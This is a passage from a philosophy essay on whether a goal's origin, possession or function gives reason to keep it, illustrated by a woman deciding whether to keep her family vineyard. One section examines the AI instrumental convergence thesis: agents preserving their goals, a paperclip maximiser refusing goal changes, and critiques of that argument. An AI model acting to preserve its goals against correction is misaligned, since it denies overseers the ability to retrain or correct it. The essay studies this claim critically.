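- The other history should be one that plausibly gives no reason. If an upbringing and a promise each gave Ines a reason of the same weight, exchanging one for the other would make no difference to the strength of her case, even though both mattered. A blow to the head that happened to leave her with the same devotion is a better comparison.
- What we hold fixed cannot include facts that contain the history, such as her being bound by a promise, or there would be nothing left to change.
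- Her apparent memories do stay fixed, so in at least one version she is wrong about her past. Someone who thinks that only facts within her reach affect what she ought to do will find no difference in the "ought", whatever the other facts favour.
- A difference doesn't show which feature produced it. The hypnotist worked faster than her parents, in secret and without affection, and we would have to vary these one at a time.

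The test shows Ines which bridge principles she is committed to, but it doesn't let her do without them, because the judgement we make about each pair is itself normative. If she finds no difference between the upbringing and the blow to the head, she should give up line 2, though her skills and friendships may still count as reasons to keep the goal.

### Three ways of begging the question

An argument begs the question when its support depends on the point in dispute. A bridge principle can do this by using a word that hides a value judgment. "My parents raised me properly" and "they indoctrinated me" may describe the same childhood, but "properly" implies approval and "indoctrinated" implies disapproval. We can check for this by replacing the word with an account of what the parents did and seeing whether the principle is still attractive. If "indoctrinated" means only that parents taught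 a child something before she could weigh alternatives, it also applies to teaching her to share her toys.

An argument with a hidden normative premise begs the question only if the other side disputes that premise. Magnus and Mandle (2014), in *What kind of is-ought gap is there*, discuss Ronald Dworkin's example of Jack, who is in great pain and whom you could easily help. Dworkin thinks that if these facts alone seem to make a good argument that you have a duty to help Jack, the argument must rely on an unstated moral premise or a morally loaded assumption about good reasoning. Few people would object to that premise, so leaving it unstated is not a fault.

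Ines would also beg the question if she judged the principle by the goal whose standing is in doubt. She might argue that a loving upbringing is a good source of goals because it gave her the vineyard, and then cite the upbringing in favour of keeping the vineyard. To avoid the circle, she needs support from elsewhere, such as other families or norms she accepts for other reasons. *Bridge Principles and Epistemic Norms* takes this approach in logic, working out which bridge principles follow from norms for belief that we have independent reason to accept. (Whether the same upbringing also shaped the mind that does the judging is a further worry.)

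The remaining danger is a regress, in which each principle needs another to give it force. The classic example is in Lewis Carroll's dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895). The Tortoise accepts that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing. He won't conclude that the sides are equal to each other, because he hasn't yet accepted that if those premises are true, the conclusion must be. Achilles persuades him to accept this as a third premise, but the Tortoise then wants a fourth, saying that if these three are true, the conclusion must be, and so on without end.

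If Ines's brother accepted lines 1 and 2 but refused to draw the conclusion without a further premise, he would be doing the same, and no number of premises would satisfy him. The usual lesson is that we follow a rule of inference when we reason, rather than adding it as another premise. Any argument would face this regress, so it is not a special objection to line 2.

But her brother is more likely to ask why he should accept line 2. If Ines answers that people should honour what their families gave them, he can ask why they should do that. This regress concerns the support for a premise rather than the step to the conclusion, and Carroll's lesson doesn't stop it.

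Ines might try to avoid defending line 2 by treating it as a rule of inference. Magnus and Mandle imagine someone who says we ought to go on a picnic because the weather is gorgeous. We can make the argument deductive by adding the premise that nice weather is a reason to have a picnic, or we can treat the step as non-deductive and add nothing. Scientists have the same choice. They infer the melting point of bismuth in general from a laboratory sample, but they don't do this with wax, whose composition varies. They can leave this difference implicit in how they draw inferences, or they can state as a premise that samples of bismuth are all the same element. Magnus and Mandle conclude that the choice is practical, and that whether there is an is-ought gap depends on how we choose to set out our reasoning.

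Ines has a strong practical case for stating the link between her upbringing and her reasons as a premise. She and her brother disagree about that link, and they can examine it more easily if she writes it down. If she called it a rule instead, their disagreement would only shift to whether the rule is a good one.

### Principles without proof

Ines can stop the regress of support by claiming that her principle is basic. Every subject has claims that people accept without deriving them from other claims. *Varieties of Normative Explanation* mentions the view that the most fundamental moral principles have no explanation, and some facts about reasons may be similar. In *The Explanatory Ambitions of Moral Principles* (2019), Berker says it is not obviously mysterious to hold that nothing explains why the way agony feels is a reason to avoid it in future.

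Line 2 is a poor candidate for a basic principle, although it would be unfair to demand a proof of it when nobody can prove that agony is bad. People who accept line 2 usually have further reasons for it, perhaps about gratitude or what families are for, and these reasons can be wrong or fail to apply to Ines. Her brother could also call his opposite principle basic, and then the two of them would have to compare how well each principle fits with everything else they believe.

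That method is called reflective equilibrium. We adjust general principles and judgements about particular cases to each other until they fit. The boy's hatred counts against line 2, but the principle would gain support if it explained many other judgements well. The method can support a principle but not prove it, since people who start with different judgements may end with different principles. It need not be circular, as long as the judgements concern enough cases besides the vineyard.

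Schurz, who formally defined bridge principles, considered a more scientific version of this idea in *Are Synthetic Bridge Principles Scientifically Justifiable?* (1997). "Synthetic" here means not true by meaning alone. Nobody observes force directly, so physicists confirm laws about it only by confirming a whole theory. Schurz concluded that ethical theories containing bridge principles cannot gain support in a similar way, because a theory's empirical success does not pass to its normative part. Reflective equilibrium avoids this difficulty only by counting moral judgements as evidence, which someone who wants support from observation alone will not accept.

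A valid argument with a contestable premise is also not necessarily circular. The premises of every valid argument guarantee its conclusion, so guaranteeing the conclusion is not enough to beg the question. Ines's brother rejects line 2, but if Ines can support it without assuming that she has a reason to keep the vineyard, they simply disagree about a premise.

### Does the principle help to make the reason obtain?

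If line 2 is true, does Ines's upbringing give her a reason by itself, or does it do so together with the principle? The dispute concerns "because" in a non-causal sense, as in "He can't legally vote because he's only eight years old". Philosophers call this relation grounding.

On a natural view, the principle is part of the explanation. In an example from David Enoch's *How Principles Ground* (2019), someone has promised to send a paper by a deadline and so ought to send it. The promise and the principle that one ought to keep promises seem to ground the obligation together. Fogal and Risberg hold a similar view and compare moral principles to causal laws, which help to explain why a cause had its effect but are not themselves causes.

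Berker argues that principles play no such part. Take two readings of line 2:

1. Necessarily, if someone's parents brought her up to have a goal, she has a reason to keep it.
2. Necessarily, if someone's parents brought her up to have a goal, that fact makes it the case that she has a reason to keep it.

If the second reading is true, Ines's upbringing is already enough to give her the reason, and the principle is redundant as a further ground. The first reading avoids this problem, but it states only that the two things always go together, which is not an explanation. Nobody would explain why a ball is red by noting that it is red and round and that everything red and round is red. We might rewrite the principle as the claim that the upbringing and this very principle together ground the reason. Berker compares a fact that includes itself among the grounds in this way to the sentence "This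 sentence is true", because nothing independent settles whether the fact obtains.

Enoch replies that there are two kinds of grounding. Ines's promise could be the whole normative ground of what she ought to do, while the metaphysical ground also includes the principle. Berker rejects this defence, arguing that if the two kinds are unrelated, it is unexplained why a principle about one should help to produce the other. If we connect them by defining normative grounding as metaphysical grounding with the principle left unmentioned, the principle refers to itself again. Haderlie and Litland (2024) answer Berker differently, with a general theory of grounding laws in which moral laws do have a role.

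Berker allows that principles may be summaries of many particular cases in which one fact makes another obtain. Fogal and Risberg object that summaries cannot explain why people who are alike in every natural respect must be alike morally. Suppose certain natural properties make Matti good. If this is only a fact about Matti, nothing guarantees that Folke, who has the same properties, is good too. A principle that covers everyone would guarantee it, provided the principle doesn't itself depend on facts about Matti and Folke. This seems to be a real problem for the summary view but not a refutation, since Berker takes no stand on what grounds the principles themselves.

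Philosophers also disagree about whether such laws could have been different. Gideon Rosen thinks they hold with what he calls normative necessity, which is weaker than metaphysical necessity. On his view, there could be a world where Ines has the same history but her upbringing gives her no reason, because the moral laws there are different. Fogal and Risberg, by contrast, assume that the most fundamental principles could not have been different.

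Whoever is right, Ines still needs line 2 in her argument, because a premise can be necessary for reaching a conclusion without being part of what makes the conclusion true. She might say, following Berker, that her upbringing alone makes it true that she has a reason, so no principle is needed. But that is itself a normative claim, and her brother denies it. Berker, too, is inclined to classify claims about what grounds normative facts as normative.

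T. M. Scanlon's distinction between pure and mixed normative claims helps to show what Ines can and cannot learn from her past. "My parents' teaching is a reason for me to keep this goal" is a mixed claim, because it is true only if they did teach her. The corresponding pure claim is that, for anyone in such circumstances, this kind of teaching would be a reason to keep the goal. If old letters revealed that a hypnotist had given her the goal instead, the mixed claim would be false, but the letters could not settle whether the pure claim is true.

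### What kind of truth it could be

A bridge principle might be analytic, that is, true because of what its words mean. Line 2 is unlikely to be analytic, since Ines's brother understands every word of it and still disagrees. "If a goal came to someone in a way that gave her a reason to keep it, she had a reason to keep it" is analytic, but to use it we would already have to know which origins give reasons. The closer a principle about origins comes to being true by definition, the more likely F already includes the answer.

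The bridge principle might instead be a synthetic identity, like that of water and H2O, between having a reason to keep a goal and having acquired it in a certain way. If these are the same thing, no one could have a reason to keep a goal she had acquired in any other way, however good the goal was. Fogal and Risberg raise another difficulty for such identities. If being right just is maximising happiness, it is hard to see how actions could be right because they maximise happiness, since nothing explains itself. For the same reason, Ines could not say that she has a reason to keep her goal because of how she acquired it.

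Finally, the principle could be a substantive normative claim, like "One ought to keep one's promises". It would not be true by definition, and people could understand it fully and still reject it. This is the most plausible reading of line 2 and of most principles people offer about the origins of goals. On this reading, Ines has to defend her principle as she would any other moral or practical claim, by testing it on cases like the boy's and explaining why that kind of origin should matter.

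## Whether already having a goal is a reason to keep it

Ines could stop arguing about her upbringing and appeal to the present instead. "However I came by it," she might tell her brother, "this is what I want now, and that's reason enough." She has then exchanged line 2 for a different principle:

*If someone has a goal, she has a reason to keep it.*

On this principle, her history is irrelevant. She has the same goal whether her parents taught it to her, a hypnotist implanted it or a promise produced it, so the variation test shows no difference between the versions of her story. But the principle is still a bridge principle, because it derives a reason from a fact about her psychology.

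### Reasons that depend on ends

People who defend something like Ines's new principle usually start from the desire-based theory of reasons. On this theory, a fact is a reason for someone to do something because doing it would help bring about something she wants. The mildew spreading through the vines is a reason for Ines to spray them, because she wants them to live, but it is no reason for a passing motorist to do so. Some versions leave out desires with faulty histories, and on those, origins matter again. On value-based theories, reasons come from what is worth doing or having, whether or not the person wants it.

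Raz gives an example that favours the value-based side. Annabel has a two-year-old child but cares only about her career. Although feeding the child is not one of her ends, it is hard to deny that she has a reason to do it, and therefore a reason to buy food. A desire-based theorist must either find another desire of hers that the food would serve or deny that she has this reason. The same difficulty underlies the remark in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that morality's rational authority seems to be under threat if practical rationality is only instrumental.

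Ines doesn't need the whole desire-based theory, only the claim that having an end is one source of reasons. Schroeder (2005), in *Instrumental Mythology*, discusses a precise version of this claim, which he calls Schema Detach:

*If an agent has an end, and an act is a necessary means for her to accomplish it, then there is a reason for her to do the act.*

If Ines has the end of keeping the vineyard going, and she can't do that without spraying, Detach implies that there is a reason for her to spray, but not what that reason is. Someone could accept Detach and hold that the reason is the mildew, or the vines' need for protection, rather than the end itself.

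### The would-be murderer

Raz rejects Detach because he thinks a would-be murderer cannot give himself a reason to poison his victim just by making it his goal to kill him. Philosophers call this a bootstrapping objection, because the murderer would be creating a reason from his decision alone.

The objection also applies to harmless goals. Suppose the reasons for selling the vineyard and for keeping it were evenly balanced, and at breakfast Ines whimsically adopted the goal of selling. If the whim created a reason, the case for selling would now be stronger. By lunch she could strengthen the case for keeping the vineyard by adopting that goal instead. A reason she can create for either goal can't help her choose between them.

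Having a goal for a long time usually creates other reasons to keep it, so having the goal can itself seem to be a reason. Raz returns to his three films to separate the two. Suppose someone who could equally well see A or B buys a ticket for A. She now has a better reason to see A. But if she intends to see A and has bought a ticket for B, she has a better reason to see B, and so a reason to change her intention. In both cases, the ticket makes the difference. Ines's skills and friendships are like the ticket. To test whether the goal itself adds anything, we can imagine that the hypnotist implanted the same devotion last night in a stranger who has no land, skills or friends in the valley. If the stranger has no reason to keep the goal this morning, then having a goal is not enough to give someone a reason to keep it.

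Still, having an end makes some difference. Raz also points out that a murderer who is set on killing but fails to take the necessary steps is irrational. He fails in the same way as someone who neglects the means to a worthy end. We therefore need to explain his irrationality without implying that he has a reason to take those steps.

### Taking the means or dropping the end

The most common account turns on what the word "ought" governs. If O stands for "it ought to be that", there are two ways to write the requirement:

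- Narrow scope: if you have the end, then O(you take the means).
- Wide scope: O(if you have the end, then you take the means).

On the narrow reading, the murderer ought to buy the poison because he has the end. On the wide reading, he ought to avoid having the end without taking the means, and he can do so by giving up the murder. The choice of reading matters here because a person can drop a goal, unlike an upbringing.

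Schroeder illustrates the logic with the example of buying milk. If you ought to buy a gallon and the shop stocks only brand A, you ought to buy brand A. If it stocks two brands, you ought to buy one of them, but it doesn't follow that you ought to buy A. The murderer similarly has two ways to comply, and it doesn't follow that he ought to take the first.

But Raz argues that reasons work differently from oughts. If you have a reason to buy milk and the shop stocks two brands, you have a reason to buy A and also a reason to buy B, though no further reason to buy both. He calls the general idea the facilitative principle. It causes trouble for anyone who puts the wide-scope requirement in terms of reasons:

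1. The murderer has a reason to ensure that he either takes the means to his end or gives it up.
2. If someone has a reason to do something that she can do in more than one way, she has a reason to do it in each of those ways.
3. Taking the means is one way for the murderer to do what he has a reason to do.
4. So he has a reason to take the means.

The murderer therefore has a reason to buy the poison, which is the conclusion the wide-scope reading was meant to avoid. Schroeder doesn't consider this decisive, because defenders of the wide-scope reading can reject line 2. But he thinks they had assumed that reasons behave like oughts, and he thinks Raz has given them an objection to answer.

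Raz himself avoids the result by rejecting line 1. On his view, someone who doesn't take the means to his end is malfunctioning, as a faulty machine might, but isn't going against any reason. Schroeder replies that Raz calls functioning well an ideal, and that it would be surprising if it never had good consequences. If there is even a slight reason to function properly, the argument in lines 2 to 4 still works. According to *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, Raz's objections are special cases of a broader worry about whether coherence matters in itself. Broome, as we saw, could find no satisfactory argument that it does. Anyone who thinks we have no reason to be coherent as such can still reject line 1.

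None of this gives Ines a reason to keep her goal. She satisfies a wide-scope requirement whether she keeps the vineyard and sprays or sells it and stops caring about it. If the requirement does generate reasons in the way Raz describes, the same steps give her a reason to drop the goal, since dropping it is the other way to comply.

Schroeder thinks the wide reading goes wrong because it treats the two ways of complying as equals. Someone who takes the means to her end does what she is under pressure to do, whereas someone who gives up the end only escapes the pressure. He compares giving up the end to persuading someone to release you from a promise. You have done nothing wrong, but you have not kept the promise. Detach explains the difference, because it implies that a person has a reason to take the means as long as she has the end. If she gives up the end, the reason disappears without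 her having acted on it.

The comparison with promises doesn't support the thought that dropping a goal is slightly shabby, though the word "escaping" may suggest it. A person whose friend releases her from a promise hasn't broken it. Likewise, if Ines gave up the vineyard, she would lose her reason to spray, so she wouldn't be failing to do anything the goal still gave her reason to do. Schroeder's asymmetry may therefore be a good argument for the narrow reading, but a reason to take the means while she has the goal is not by itself a reason to keep the goal.

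### Very weak reasons

Detach applies to every end, including pointless and wicked ones. It implies that someone whose end is to count the blades of grass on the White House lawn has a reason to apply for security clearance, and that an aspiring axe-murderer has a reason to practise his swing. Most philosophers take such examples as refutations of Detach. Schroeder answers that we should distrust any intuition that there is *no* reason to do something, because a claim that there is a reason sounds false whenever the reason is very weak.

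He explains this by how people talk. We mostly mention reasons to help someone decide, so a listener assumes that any reason we mention is important enough to deserve her attention. She assumes this even more firmly if we say there is a reason without saying what it is, because almost everything has some trivial reason in its favour and there would be little point in mentioning that.

His example is that you have a reason to eat your car. This sounds plainly false. He then gives the reason, which is that the car contains your recommended daily allowance of iron, and the claim sounds a little less absurd. He adds that this is about as poor as reasons get, and that you would be irrational even to consider it. Many people are then willing to accept the claim. The grass-counter's reason might similarly exist but be too slight for anyone to mention.

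Schroeder also draws on cases in which one fact weakens the support another provides. Suppose you see Tom Grabit leave a library, pull a book from under his shirt and run off cackling. This is some reason to believe that he stole it. It is a worse reason if Tom has an identical twin, and worse still if there is a third identical brother. Since the third brother can weaken the reason further, the twin did not destroy it. If each brother is equally likely to be the one you saw, the chance that it was Tom is one half with two brothers, one third with three, and lower with each extra brother, but never zero. But if you then notice cameras and hear a director call for another take, you seem to have no reason left to think that Tom stole anything. Schroeder suggests that this case differs only in degree, and that the reason survives with minimal weight. The wickedness of an end could likewise reduce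 the reason to take the means to minimal weight without eliminating it.

The suggestion about the far end is the weakest part of this, because a quantity that shrinks as the number of brothers grows may disappear once the whole scene turns out to be a performance. The argument about how people talk is persuasive, but it would protect nearly any principle. Ines could use it to defend line 2, insisting that the boy whose parents raised him to hate the neighbours has a reason to keep his goal, only a tiny one. Her brother could use it to claim that everyone has a tiny reason to drop whatever their parents taught them. The argument weakens counterexamples to a principle but doesn't support the principle itself. For that support, Schroeder relies on the asymmetry between satisfying and escaping, and on the fact that an end is always available to help explain the reason to take the means, whereas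 a reason that applied to everyone, whatever they were like, would have no such explanation.

He also writes that he doesn't really know what to think about Detach if an end is something a person intends, which is the sense that matters most here. He thinks all reasons derive from desires.

### From pursuing a goal to keeping it

Suppose that Detach is true. It concerns means, and Ines asked about the goal itself. To connect the two, she could argue that keeping a goal is one of the means to achieving it:

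1. I have the goal of keeping the vineyard going.
2. I can't achieve it unless I keep the goal.
3. If I have a goal, there is a reason for me to do whatever is necessary to achieve it.
4. So there is a reason for me to keep the goal.

The argument is valid, and line 3 is Detach. Whether line 2 is true depends on the circumstances. It would be true if Ines were the only person willing to look after the vines and would neglect them as soon as she stopped caring. But if the neighbour plans to keep making wine and has more money than she does, the vineyard may do better once she has sold it and lost interest. Having a goal can also make it harder to achieve. If Ines's devotion makes her so anxious that she digs up healthy plants to check their roots, she would serve the vineyard best by caring about it less.

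Even where line 2 holds, the same argument gives the murderer a reason to keep his goal. If a long talk with his sister would cure him of wanting to kill, Detach gives him a reason to avoid her. A person with two incompatible goals would also have a reason to keep both. If Ines had come to want a life at sea as well as loving the vineyard, she would have a reason to protect each goal from the other.

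This reason also depends, oddly, on the goal it supports. Ines is asking whether to keep the goal, but the reason lasts only as long as she has it. If she dropped the goal, the reason would disappear too, and she would have nothing to regret having ignored. Such a reason may be real, but it would hardly persuade someone who had begun to doubt that the vineyard was worth devoting her life to.

Raz's facilitative principle helps her more. He thinks we have reason to facilitate whatever is worthwhile, whether or not it is one of our ends. If the vineyard is worth keeping and her devotion keeps it going, she has a reason to stay devoted. But this reason comes from the vineyard's value, so she would have had it before she adopted the goal, and she wouldn't have it if the vineyard were worthless.

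### The prediction that agents preserve their goals

Writers on artificial intelligence use a similar argument to predict behaviour. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom both argued that capable agents with very different final goals will tend to share certain intermediate goals, because these are useful for achieving almost anything. Bostrom called this the instrumental convergence thesis. One of these intermediate goals is to keep one's final goals unchanged. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) gives the usual explanation that an agent is more likely to achieve its goal if its future versions share it.

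The standard illustration is a machine whose only goal is to produce paperclips. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) describes a case in which something prompts such a machine to consider whether preserving ecosystems might be a better goal. The machine chooses whichever goal would lead to more paperclips, which is nearly always the one it already has. One exception is when a more powerful machine kidnaps it and orders it to change its goal. If obeying would lead to more paperclips than refusing, a paperclip maximiser should obey.

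*Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* states the argument in terms of a utility function, a rule that scores outcomes. If an agent cares only about maximising its score and can foresee that an action will change the function, it will never choose that action, because it would then stop maximising the original score.

This is a prediction about what such agents will do, and it can be true even if none of them has a normative reason to do it. According to *Instrumental succession*, Omohundro used the word "drive" for a tendency or disposition, not anything psychological, and Bostrom avoided the word partly because it suggested human motives. When Bostrom calls goal preservation useful, he means that it makes the agent more likely to achieve its goal. The murderer is more likely to kill if he goes on wanting to, but it doesn't follow that he has any reason to go on wanting to. Getting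 from "useful for the goal" to "favoured by a reason" requires another bridge principle, Detach or something like it.

Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom's argument also requires an account of what it is to promote a goal. On one common account, an act promotes a goal if it makes success more likely, but this requires a baseline for comparison. Ines's devotion makes the vineyard more likely to survive than if the land were abandoned, but perhaps less likely than if the neighbour ran it.

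J. Dmitri Gallow tested the thesis with decision theory, the formal study of choices under uncertainty. He considered an agent with randomly chosen basic desires and asked whether instrumental rationality would bias its choices in any particular direction. He found a bias towards preserving its own desires, as Bostrom had conjectured, but no similar bias towards several other items on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources. This gives some formal support to goal preservation as a tendency, though the tendency could have many exceptions. A result about what an agent will probably choose, given its desires, also doesn't settle whether there is any reason to have those desires.

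### The timing problem

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. They distinguish means-rationality, which is adopting suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends on the basis of reasons. The convergence thesis concerns only the first, since it is meant to hold for agents with any ends at all. In outline, the argument is as follows:

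1. Means-rationality requires an agent to take the required means to the goals it has.
2. While an agent still has a goal, it cannot yet have failed to achieve that goal through abandoning it.
3. After abandoning the goal, the agent no longer has it, so means-rationality no longer requires it to take the means.
4. So at no time does abandoning a goal make the agent fail to take a required means to a goal it has.
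5. So abandoning a goal is not instrumentally irrational.

They reject the claim that rational agents will tend to preserve their goals because doing so makes them better at achieving those goals.

In an example from a LessWrong discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Ronya has a goal on Monday night of eating cake whenever someone offers it. She then decides to give it up, and on Tuesday she turns down a slice. A critic counts this as a failure because she was offered cake and didn't eat it, but Southan doesn't, because she no longer had the goal on Tuesday.

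Marian's case is harder for defenders of the timing argument. She wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day, but she doesn't press it. She paints on the first day and no longer has the goal on the second, so the timing argument implies that she is never irrational. The critic objects that she is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants the wall to be blue and knows that it won't be unless she presses it.

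Southan and his co-authors anticipated this objection. They accept that it is normally irrational for an agent to ensure now that it will later lack the means it needs. But they make an exception when the means is the goal itself, because the agent can then fail only when it no longer has the goal. The critic replies that means-irrationality is failing to take the necessary means, not failing to achieve the goal.

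The critic seems to be right about this. A painter who does everything properly but loses the wall in an earthquake has failed without being irrational. Another who never buys any paint, but whose landlord happens to paint the wall blue, has succeeded despite being irrational. So the date of Marian's failure doesn't settle whether or when she was irrational. Throughout the first day she has the goal, believes that pressing the button is necessary, and doesn't press it. Even the wide-scope requirement forbids that combination. She could have met the requirement by giving up the goal then, but she didn't.

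The argument is stronger when someone gives up a goal simply by deciding to. If Ronya stops intending to eat cake the moment she decides to stop, she at no point has the goal while neglecting the means. On the wide reading, she has done one of the two things the requirement allows. Ines is considering this kind of decision, so the objection from Marian doesn't show that making it would be irrational. The objection would apply if she still intended the vineyard to go on but knowingly arranged to lose that goal, say by booking the hypnotist for next month.

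### Paperclips and cakes

Another participant in the LessWrong discussion put the objection in terms of an agent that makes paperclips and could come to prefer cakes. With some simple numbers, suppose the agent makes 10 paperclips on the first day. On the second it can either make 10 more or switch to the goal of making cakes and make 10 of those. There are two obvious ways to score the plans:

| Plan | Day 1 | Day 2 | Score by the first day's goal | Score by the goal held each day |
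|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the goal | 10 paperclips | 10 paperclips | 20 | 20 |
| Switch on day 2 | 10 paperclips | 10 cakes | 10 | 20 |

The first rule adds up V₀(sₜ) over all times t, where sₜ is the state of the world at time t and V₀ is how the agent scores states at the start. The second adds up Vₜ(sₜ), where Vₜ is how the agent scores states at t. Switching goals halves the agent's score under the first rule, so the agent should keep its goal, but keeping and switching score the same under the second.

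The tie depends on the numbers and on treating one cake as worth one paperclip. Suppose the agent could switch instead to wanting there to be sand on a certain beach, which already had 1,000 grains. Under the second rule, it would score 10 for the first day and 1,000 for the second, so it should switch at once. One participant said that, in general, an agent following this rule would want to give itself goals that were very easy to achieve. So the second rule doesn't make agents indifferent to changes in their goals. Few people would want to live by it either, since Ines would not solve her problem by coming to want only that the sun should rise.

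In reply to a critic, Southan said that his timing argument assumes neither the second rule nor an agent that ignores the future. He thinks an agent can consider the future from the standpoint of its present goal and also take into account that it won't have that goal by then. He claims that "goal abandonment does not dissatisfy anything", not that switching goals satisfies the agent as much as keeping its present one would.

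That leaves a disagreement about what it is to have a goal. Someone who cares about the vineyard usually wants the vines to live whether or not she still cares about them in ten years. For her, the first rule seems the natural one, and by that rule giving up the goal has a drawback as long as the vines depend on her. Another participant argued that a goal without such a desire is hardly a goal. Southan defines a goal simply as an end that an agent intends to bring about, and he doubts that we should expect every possible agent to care about its ends as people do.

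He denies only that rationality forbids dropping a goal. He grants that preserving a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and that doing so can be instrumentally rational. Of the four conclusions that Ines has to keep apart, the timing argument therefore challenges "it would be irrational to drop the goal" but not "she has some reason to keep it". He also allows for other kinds of reasons to keep a goal. If having consistent values makes someone's life go better, she makes a mistake about her own good by giving them up, though she isn't instrumentally irrational. If Ines would be miserable without the vineyard, that would be a reason to stay devoted to it, whoever or whatever caused her devotion.

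### Demands across time

Having a goal might also matter if rationality requires some constancy, so that a person who wanted something yesterday needs an excuse for not wanting it today.

Michael Bratman's work on intention, especially *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), contains a well-known defence of sticking to one's intentions. People have many decisions to make and little time, so it helps to settle some matters and leave them settled. If Ines has decided to replant the lower slope in March, she can order the vines and hire help, and her workers can plan around her. None of this would be possible if she reopened the question every morning. Bratman concludes that a sensible person resists reconsidering her intentions without good cause, but not that an intention is itself a further reason to do what she intends. That further claim would invite the bootstrapping objection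 again.

Broome has proposed something closer to a strict requirement. Roughly, if someone intends to do something, rationality requires her to go on intending it unless something cancels the intention, such as changing her mind when she thinks the matter over. This would explain what is wrong with a person whose intentions disappear for no reason. It wouldn't require Ines to keep her goal, because she is thinking the matter over. By Bratman's standard, learning how she came by the goal and having an offer from a neighbour are also good reasons to reconsider. Both accounts mainly guard against forgetting a goal or reconsidering it needlessly, so they offer little guidance to someone who is already asking whether a goal is worth having.

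Brian Hedden denies that there are any such requirements. On his view, known as time-slice rationality, what it is rational for someone to think or intend at a given moment depends only on her state of mind at that moment. Her earlier attitudes have no more direct authority over her than another person's would. If she remembers thinking carefully about the vineyard last year, the memory may be evidence that it is worth keeping, just as a wise friend's opinion might be. But if she now sees no reason to keep it, she isn't irrational merely because she has changed her mind.

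Many goals take a long time to achieve, which is a difficulty for a view that looks only at moments. Supèr (2023), in *Instrumental rationality in temporally and collectively extended action*, describes someone who enjoys treats. One treat makes almost no difference to her health, but many treats every day will damage it. Sergio Tenenbaum holds that she can be rational each time she eats one and still be irrational over the whole period, while Chrisoula Andreou is sceptical. Ines could lose the vineyard in this way if pruning one more row made no noticeable difference on any single afternoon.

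Tenenbaum's theory takes the extended action as the basic case. *Rational Powers in Action III* uses the example of baking a cake, which has gaps when the baker does things that are no part of baking. He holds that the principle of instrumental reasoning applies to the pursuit as a whole. If he is right, Hedden's view misses something about people who have a goal over a long period and never quite get round to it. But the criticism of the woman with the treats is that she still wants to be healthy while she eats them. It wouldn't apply to Ines if she gave up the goal and sold the land, because she would then have no pursuit to neglect.

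## Whether a goal's purpose or function gives its holder a reason

If merely having a goal isn't enough to give Ines a reason to keep it, perhaps she should ask what the goal is for. Her parents wanted someone to run the vineyard when they grew old, and they brought her up to love it so that she would. In the version with the inherited attachment, natural selection favoured a love of land in her ancestors because it kept them where they could feed their children. Either way the goal has a job to do, and she might think this counts in its favour. The principle would be:

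*If a designer or natural selection gave an agent a goal in order to achieve something, the agent has a reason to keep it.*

The principle involves both a goal and the purpose it was given for, and these can differ. Ines's goal is to keep the vineyard going, but her parents gave her that goal so that they would have a comfortable old age. If her father has died and her mother has a good pension, the purpose has lapsed although the goal hasn't, and anyone who accepts the principle has to decide whether the reason has lapsed too. Natural selection doesn't aim at anything, so for goals that come from it, we also need to explain what "in order to" means.

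### From the sea captain to the good farmer

Alasdair MacIntyre's *After Virtue* (1981) contains an argument that he credits to Prior:

1. He is a sea captain.
2. So he ought to do whatever a sea captain ought to do.

MacIntyre concludes, in a passage that *MacIntyre on the Is-Ought Problem* (2015) quotes at length, that an "is" premise can sometimes entail an "ought".

Pigden (1989), in *Logic and the Autonomy of Ethics*, argues that the "ought" in Prior's argument about undertakers is vacuous, and the captain's "ought" can be replaced just as easily with another verb. "He is a sea captain" also entails that he regrets whatever every sea captain regrets, and we learn nothing about his regrets from that.

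To reach a definite conclusion, we have to specify what sea captains ought to do, and it is easy to change the meaning of "ought" while doing so. Judged as a captain, the master of a slave ship ought to bring his captives to port alive and on time, but he ought not to be carrying them at all. If "what a sea captain ought to do" means what makes someone good at the job, it doesn't follow that this man ought, all things considered, to do it. If it means what captains really ought to do, the inference is valid, but he can't learn what that is from any description of the job.

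MacIntyre argues that if a watch is inaccurate and too heavy to carry comfortably, it follows that it is a bad watch. Likewise, if a farmer gets the district's best yield per acre, has the most effective programme of soil renewal and wins the prizes for his dairy herd, it follows that he is a good farmer. MacIntyre calls "watch" and "farmer" functional concepts because we define them by the purpose that watches and farmers characteristically serve. So anyone who knows what a watch is also knows what would make one good.

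Vallicella, in *After MacIntyre*, objects that the argument about the watch leaves out the premise that every inaccurate watch is a bad one, and that MacIntyre has smuggled an evaluation into his definition. Vallicella adds that if accuracy were part of what it is to be a watch, nobody could ever repair one, since a slow watch would not be a watch. MacIntyre can reply that a slow watch is still a thing for telling the time, though it does so badly, and that the dictionary definition Vallicella prefers, a portable timepiece, also mentions this purpose. The charge of smuggling is harder to dismiss, but Ines doesn't need to settle it. If the inference is valid, it shows that the watch is bad, which may give the owner a reason to replace it if she has trains to catch, but doesn't give the watch a reason to do anything.

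Farmers, unlike watches, can have reasons. But when we call someone a good farmer, we are judging how well they farm, not whether they should keep farming. If Ines has the best yields in the valley, her brother can admire them and still advise her to sell the farm.

MacIntyre can reply that in the classical tradition "man" was itself a functional concept, like "watch" or "farmer", so a good man was one who fulfilled his function well. To be a man was to fill a set of roles, such as member of a family, citizen, soldier and servant of God, each with its own point. If human beings have a function, Ines can't escape its standard by giving up farming, because she would still be a human being. MacIntyre traces this way of thinking to forms of social life older than Aristotle, and he holds that it ends when people think of the individual as existing before and apart from all roles. Ines already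 thinks of herself that way when she asks whether to go on being the daughter who keeps the vineyard. MacIntyre can explain why an ancient Greek would have found her question odd, but she still needs an argument that she has such a function and that having it gives her a reason.

### Functions that come from history

Larry Wright's *Functions* (1973) gives an account of purpose that covers both design and natural selection. The function of X is to do Z when X is there because it does Z, and Z is a consequence of X's being there. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump blood, because only the pumping explains why animals have hearts. Likewise, a cup has a handle because handles let people hold hot cups.

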